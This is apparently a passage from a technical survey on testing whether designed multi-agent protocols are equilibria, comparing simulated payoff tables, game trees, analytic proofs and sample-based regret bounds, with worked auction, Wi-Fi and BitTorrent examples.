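In the 2025 study, Konicki and colleagues built trees with a version of PSRO, the loop that adds trained best responses to the list. Each branch is a whole neural-network policy, which a player follows until its next decision point in the tree, where it can switch to another. The tree can therefore leave out most of the detail of the simulated game, even though the policies still use it.

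The method adds each new policy at no more than *M* information sets per player, because adding every new policy at every decision point would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 information sets after only five rounds. It draws these sets at random, favouring those with the highest score. The score is the gain from the new policy at that point multiplied by the probability that play reaches it. For example, a gain of 4 at a point that play reaches 10% of the time scores 0.4, less than a gain of 1 at a point that play always reaches.

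The method then divides a fixed budget of simulation runs equally among the new combinations of policies. If a round has 100 runs and creates 25 combinations, each gets four. Adding branches covers more of the game but leaves fewer runs for each combination.

Konicki and colleagues tested this on a bargaining game in which two players divide a set of items over five rounds. Each player has a private fallback offer and can reveal whether it is high or low. The tree version reached lower regret than the table version even with *M* = 1. Setting *M* to 4 or 8 worked better than smaller or larger values.

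They also found that, at *M* = 4 and *M* = 8, the best-response search reduced regret faster against a subgame perfect equilibrium than against an ordinary Nash equilibrium. They suggest that equilibria that rely on non-credible threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game, but say this needs more work to confirm.

The ordinary solver did not happen to find subgame perfect equilibria. In the bargaining game, its solutions had worst-case subgame regrets roughly a thousand times larger than those of the solver designed for subgame perfection. An analyst who solves a table in the usual way should therefore not assume that the threats in the solution are credible.

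#### Computing perfect Bayesian equilibria

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, by the same researchers, gives an algorithm for two-player game trees. It adapts *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which repeatedly simulates play and shifts each player towards actions that would have done better. The standard algorithm gives little weight to situations that the other player's choices make unlikely, so a bad response to an unexpected move can go uncorrected. The new algorithm weighs each situation as if play had reached it, using the player's beliefs, and updates those beliefs after every iteration.

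Counterfactual regret minimization provably converges in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The remaining regret at any information set is at most the payoff range times the number of actions, divided by the square root of the number of iterations. With a payoff range of 10, four actions and 10,000 iterations, the bound is 0.4.

In practice it did much better, even in games the proof does not cover. On about 2,000 empirical games with payoffs of around 10, the largest regret at any information set averaged about 0.01 after only 500 iterations. It usually took longer to run than the standard algorithm, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

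Using these equilibria to guide the search for new policies helped in a card-like game where one player never sees the other's current move, but there was no clear winner in the bargaining game. The researchers think this is because most of the bargaining trees had little hidden information left after the opening moves, so beliefs had little to add.

### When a tester should pay for the tree

A tester doesn't need a tree if the policies don't react to one another, or if the punishment comes from something the participants can't change, such as an outside auditor.

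If participants can change their software, a tester with a fixed target can usually begin with a simpler check. The tester forces the deviation that the punishment should deter, then runs a best-response search for the punisher from that point. In the entry game, the search would find that sharing earns the incumbent 4 more than fighting. If the gain exceeds the threshold τ, the tester should replace the punishment with the better response and repeat the original test. With the incumbent sharing, the newcomer gains 4 by entering, so the target fails. The simulation must run long enough to capture any later benefit of punishing, such as discouraging the next newcomer.

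This check is harder when the punisher can't be sure that anyone has cheated. Suppose one sender in a hundred is attacking a server, with the same attack, detection and false-alarm rates as in the routing study. If the first message raises an alarm, the probability that the sender is an attacker is about 32%. If the first two messages both raise alarms, it is about 96%. Cutting the sender off might be worthwhile after two alarms but not after one, so the tester has to check both cases.

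A tree is worth building when there are many such points, when players can hide or reveal information over several rounds, or when the target has failed and the designer wants a replacement whose threats are credible. The tree should include only events that change what players know or can do. Even then, a punishment that looks credible in the tree may stop being credible when the analyst adds a response that leaves the punisher better off.

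## How the test compares with analytic equilibrium analysis

If a game is simple enough to write as a set of formulas, an analyst may be able to prove without simulation that no deviation from the target profile is profitable. The proof covers every policy the formulas allow, including ones nobody has thought of, and often a whole range of conditions. But it applies only to the game in the formulas, which usually omit much of the real system. A simulator can include much more of the system, but a simulated payoff table covers only the policies the analyst listed or found by searching, at the settings that were simulated.

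### One auction tested both ways

Two bidders compete for one item. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder knows only its own value for the item, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The designed policy is to bid half one's value.

To prove that this is an equilibrium, suppose the rival follows the policy. The rival's bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of $b$ in that range wins with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ expects to earn

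$$2b\,(v-b),$$

which is largest at $b = v/2$. Bidding above 0.5 only raises the price, since 0.5 already wins. The regret is therefore zero for every value, against every rule for turning values into bids. The same argument works for any number of bidders. If $n-1$ rivals each bid $(n-1)/n$ of their values, the chance of winning is proportional to $b^{n-1}$, and $(v-b)\,b^{n-1}$ is largest at $b = (n-1)v/n$. With payoff tables, the analyst would need a new test for each $n$.

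A tester with a simulator would compare the designed policy with a few alternatives, such as bidding 0.4 or 0.6 of one's value. Against a rival who follows the design, the exact figures are:

| Share of value bid | Expected payoff | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1667 | 0.186 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.215 |
| 0.6 | 0.1537 | 0.148 |

The tester sees only noisy estimates of these payoffs. It takes about 7,300 independent runs of each policy to make the gap between the top two payoffs equal to two standard errors, or about 1,300 paired runs with shared random seeds. Bidding 0.45 of one's value lowers the payoff by only 0.0017 relative to the designed policy, and detecting that gap to the same standard takes about 109,000 independent runs of each.

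But the proof assumes that all values are equally likely. Suppose instead that high values are more common, so that the chance of a value below $x$ is $x^2$. Against a rival who bids half its value, the best response is to bid two-thirds of one's value, up to a maximum bid of 0.5. This earns 0.223, while the designed policy earns 0.200, so the regret is 0.023, or 11% of a compliant bidder's earnings.

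The tester can allow for this just by changing how the simulator draws the values. But with the same three policies, the best deviation in the table would be to bid 0.6, which gains only 0.005. The table would correctly show that the policy is no longer an equilibrium, but would understate the regret by nearly four-fifths.

### Proofs about designed systems

Real protocols are much more complicated than this auction, so anyone proving something about them has to simplify. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, give a general technique for proving that self-interested nodes will run the software a designer wrote for them. They describe an election in which nodes report their computing power and the most powerful one must do a large computation. A node whose owner doesn't want the job could understate its power, tamper with the messages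 it passes on, or miscalculate the result.

Their technique splits a protocol into phases. For each phase, the analyst proves that a node can't benefit from any combination of lying about itself, mishandling messages and computing wrongly. To keep the phases separate, the protocol has to certify each one before the next begins. Shneidman and Parkes used the technique to extend an existing mechanism for finding the cheapest routes between networks. The mechanism's designers had assumed that nodes would compute and pass on messages honestly, and the extension gives nodes no incentive to do otherwise.

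The resulting equilibrium is stronger than the one usually tested with a payoff table. Each node does best by following the protocol if the others do, whatever private information the others have. A payoff table usually shows only that following is best on average. But the technique needs a centralised version of the mechanism in which honesty is already everyone's best policy. It also assumes that nodes are rational and don't collude, so it would not cover two backup operators who vouch for each other.

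Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues (2005) show in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* that the standard Wi-Fi protocol is not an equilibrium. Devices that share a channel each wait a random number of time slots before transmitting, up to a limit called the contention window, and widen the window after a collision. A cheater keeps a small fixed window $W$, so it transmits in a fraction $2/(W+1)$ of the slots. Čagalj and colleagues prove that a device always gets more data through by shrinking its own window, unless another device is already transmitting in every slot.

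Suppose two cheaters both use a window of 3. Each transmits in half the slots and gets a packet through in a quarter of them. If one cuts its window to 1, it transmits in every slot and gets a packet through in half of them, while the other gets nothing through. In every equilibrium among cheaters, at least one has a window of 1. If two or more do, every packet collides. Čagalj and colleagues then design a protocol that detects and punishes greedy devices and steers the cheaters to an efficient equilibrium.

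They get these results by assuming that all the devices can hear one another, stay in one place, always have packets to send, all of the same size, and care only about throughput. The collapse depends on the last assumption. If each transmission used even a little battery power, a device whose packets all collided would do better by transmitting less. They checked their throughput formula in a network simulator with 20 devices and one cheater, and it matched well. But the simulated devices could all hear one another, so this check didn't test the formula on networks where some can't.

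A proof may cover only one of a participant's decisions. In introduction-based routing, Al-Bayaty and Kreidl's result on reputation thresholds rests on assumptions about attacks and detection, and covers only the choice to keep or close a connection. Caldwell and Kreidl (2014), in *On the use of feedback in an introduction-based reputation protocol*, later modeled how nodes generate and interpret feedback about one another when a connection closes. Wellman and colleagues expect that analysts could study each part of the protocol this way, but probably only for highly simplified networks.

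### A protocol that was an equilibrium in only one model

Equilibrium results can depend heavily on the choice of model, as with BitTorrent. *Design Space Analysis for Modeling Incentives in Distributed Systems* (Rahman, Vinkó et al., 2011) describes an earlier proof that BitTorrent's tit-for-tat rule is a Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions. Other researchers later found ways to exploit the rule, such as BitTyrant.

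Rahman and colleagues modeled BitTorrent with fast and slow users. BitTorrent programs regularly send data to a new partner in case it turns out to be faster than the current ones. When a fast user tries out a slow one, the slow user's program drops another slow user to send data back. The fast user soon moves on, so the slow user has given up a lasting partner for a brief one. A program that prefers partners with upload speeds close to its user's own avoids this loss. Its user does better than everyone else in a population of ordinary BitTorrent users, so BitTorrent's rule is not an equilibrium in this model.

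They proved that the new rule, Birds, is an equilibrium in the same model. They then simulated a wide range of protocol variants and found several that beat Birds, both on the system's overall performance and in competition with other variants. They argue that complex protocols have too many arbitrary settings for a simple model to cover, and that participants can exploit any of these settings.

### When the formulas don't match the system

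A proof can be correct but apply to the wrong game because of a simple mistake. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) audited the first release of their own study, in which seven language models played strategic games against one another. In one game, each of two players receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4. If it is true, the challenger loses 2 and the claimant gains 2.

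In the first release, bluffing rates were calculated with formulas whose payoffs differed from those in the program. In the resulting candidate equilibrium, players bluff only by claiming 6 and challenge every claim of 5 or 6. In the game as implemented, a player who follows this profile against another doing the same earns about 1.40 a round, and the best response earns about 1.05 more. About 0.72 of that gain comes from bluffing 4 with a low number, since nobody challenges a claim of 4. The other 0.33 or so comes from not challenging claims of 5, which are always true.

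Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the candidate with an equilibrium computed exactly from the implemented payoffs, and checked it with a separate best-response calculation. Players whose number is 3 or less bluff two-thirds of the time in the new equilibrium, compared with 34% in the old candidate. A regret calculation in the actual program would have caught the original error, and anyone proving something about a system that already exists as code should run one.

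Analysts may also make their formulas differ from the system on purpose. For example, they usually assume that nobody can break a system's cryptography, although a player can always try to guess a secret key. If a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$ and a success is worth $2^{130}$, the expected gain is 4. Strictly speaking, the design is then not an equilibrium, even though a guess will almost certainly never succeed.

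Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, deal with this by changing the definition of equilibrium. They compare the average payoffs from $m$ plays of the target and $m$ plays of the deviation, much as a tester does with simulation runs. A profile is a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium* if no deviation has the higher average noticeably more often than the lower one. They prove that a Nash equilibrium of the game with perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the real game, as long as the cryptography's security rests on assumptions about the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem. The result doesn't hold if security rests on an assumption about behaviour, such as most participants being honest, because the analysis is meant to find out whether participants have reason to be honest.

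### Bounding every deviation from samples

Some methods combine proof with simulation. They sample payoffs but use the structure of the game to bound the gain from every deviation, including those nobody simulated. These methods, developed mainly for auctions, give an upper bound on regret, whereas a best-response search gives a lower bound.

Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, study auctions where bidders can bid on bundles of goods. They warn of "false precision" when an algorithm considers only some of the possible bids. If the analyst allows only bids of zero, for example, the algorithm immediately reports an equilibrium with zero regret. Their own algorithm therefore uses a simplified set of policies to search quickly for a candidate profile, then checks the candidate against every possible bid for every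 possible value.

The check needs only finitely many calculations. In the two-bidder auction, suppose the rival bids half its value and the candidate policy bids 0.25 for every value from 0.5 up to 0.6. With the bid fixed, the bidder's expected payoff is linear in its value. The best possible payoff is the maximum of many such linear functions, one for each bid, so it is convex. The gain from deviating is the difference between the two payoffs, so it is also convex and is largest at one end of the interval. At 0.5, bidding 0.25 is already best, so the gain is zero. At 0.6, bidding 0.25 earns 0.175 and the best bid, 0.30, earns 0.180. Two best-response calculations are therefore enough to bound the gain at every value in the interval by 0.005.

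This argument requires values to have known limits and payoffs to equal the value of the goods won minus the price paid. Bidders' values must also be independent, because otherwise rivals' likely bids would change with a bidder's own value and the payoff lines would no longer be straight. When these conditions fail, Bosshard and colleagues use an estimate without a guarantee. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) extends the approach to auctions held one after another.

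According to Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, the bound of Bosshard and colleagues leaves out two errors, one from estimating expected payoffs by sampling and one from searching for the best bid at each point. Pieroth and Sandholm's own bound covers both. It builds on Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, who used samples of bidders' values to bound what a bidder could gain by lying when everyone else bids truthfully. Pieroth and Sandholm extend this to other bidding policies, and illustrate the problem with the same kind of two-bidder auction:

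1. Draw $N$ of the rival's bids at random.
2. For each of the bidder's possible values and each bid on a fine grid, average the gain from switching to that bid over the $N$ samples.
3. Take the largest average gain and add margins for the sampling error and for the bids between grid points.

The sampling margin has to hold for every value and every bid at once. With a failure probability of $\delta$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, it is

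$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bidders and $d$, the *pseudo-dimension*, measures how varied the payoff functions are. In this auction $d$ is 2. At 95% confidence, 10,000 samples give a margin of 0.31, nearly twice the average payoff. Ten million samples reduce it to 0.012. Each sample is just a random draw of a bid, so ten million are feasible here, but they would be out of reach if each one took a ten-minute network simulation.

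The grid margin is harder to control because the payoff jumps when a bid passes the rival's. If many of the rival's bids fell at almost the same point, a tiny increase could win far more often, and a grid might miss it. In this auction the rival's bids are evenly spread, so few of them fall between a bid and its nearest grid point, which is at most 0.001 away. Pieroth and Sandholm's formula then bounds the error at about 0.009. The grid over the bidder's own values adds another error of the same kind. With ten million samples, the test can show that regret is below roughly 0.03 for every value and against every bid, whereas the algebraic proof shows that it is exactly zero.

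Pieroth and Sandholm require each policy's bid to change smoothly with the value, neither too fast nor too slowly, to make sure that bids are spread out. This excludes bidders who submit the same bid over a range of values, as they might with a limited budget. If bidders' values depend on one another, the guarantee covers only the average gain over a bidder's possible values.

Pieroth and Sandholm also found an error in one of Balcan and colleagues' results on dependent values, and Balcan and colleagues retracted the result. It covered only deviations in which a bidder makes the same false report whatever its true value. In the two-bidder auction, if both bidders bid their full values, they earn nothing. A bidder who switches to the best fixed bid, 0.25, gains 0.0625 on average, but one who switches to bidding half its value gains 0.0833. A correct bound has to cover deviations that depend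 on what the bidder knows.

### Proof, table or both

| Method | Deviations covered | Game covered | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every policy in the model | The formulas, often for a range of settings | The model leaves out something important |
| Sample-based bound | Every policy, under certain conditions | So far, mainly auctions | The bound is too wide to be useful |
| Payoff table with search | Policies listed or found | Anything the simulator can run, at chosen settings | The search misses a policy, or the simulator is wrong |

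A proof is better when the analyst can write down the payoffs without leaving out incentives that matter, especially when participants are likely to look hard for loopholes. It also shows the designer how to choose the settings. A simulated payoff table is better when incentives depend on timing, congestion or other details that would make the formulas unsolvable.

The two methods work well together, as the backup game shows. Let $a$ be the chance of an audit in a given month. Deleting the files saves 2 a month and costs $15a$ in expected fines, so following the policy is at least as good whenever $a$ is at least 2/15, or about 13%. This formula covers every audit rate at once, but it leaves out the trick of copying files back for each audit, which a search in a richer simulator could find. Once the analyst knows about the trick and includes its cost of $5a$, the formulas show that the designer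 must audit in at least 40% of months to deter both kinds of cheating. A table of simulated payoffs at audit rates of 10% and 20% would show that both rates fail, but not what rate is high enough.

The analyst can also start with a proof and then simulate a version of the system that drops the proof's least realistic assumptions. Wellman and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Chen and Leneutre that did this for wireless devices that tamper with their contention windows.

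### Checking the simulator

A simulator is also a model, so its payoff table can be misleading in the same way as an oversimplified proof. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found such a fault in their study. They had limited the length of the models' replies, and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing usable. The software then silently filled in a default move. In their first-price auctions, which had the same rules as the example above but values up to 100, the default was to bid half the value. This happened for 88.8% of the replies of one model, Kimi K2, so it appeared to play the equilibrium almost perfectly when most of its bids were defaults.

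A tester can catch many such errors by running the simulator on a case with a known solution. In the two-bidder auction, a bidder who bids half its value against another who does the same should earn 0.1667 on average. But a simulator that replaced every bid with half the value would pass that check. The tester should also simulate a policy that isn't an equilibrium, such as bidding 0.4 of one's value against the same opponent, which should earn 0.1600. If it earns 0.1667, the simulator isn't using the policy's bids. Reading a sample of the raw logs can reveal faults that don't show up in the averages.

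The tester needs measurements from outside the simulator to find out whether it also resembles the real system. Rahman and colleagues ran some of the protocols they had found in a modified BitTorrent program on a computer cluster, where the new protocols outperformed the standard one. If the simulated participants are language models, the wording of their prompts is also part of the simulator. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote the bluffing game's prompt without changing its payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

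The tester will still have to guess some settings, such as how often disks fail or how quickly a rival reacts. Repeating the test at the highest and lowest plausible values of each setting shows which guesses affect the result. If changing one guess turns a pass into a fail, measuring that setting in the real system will help more than running more simulations.
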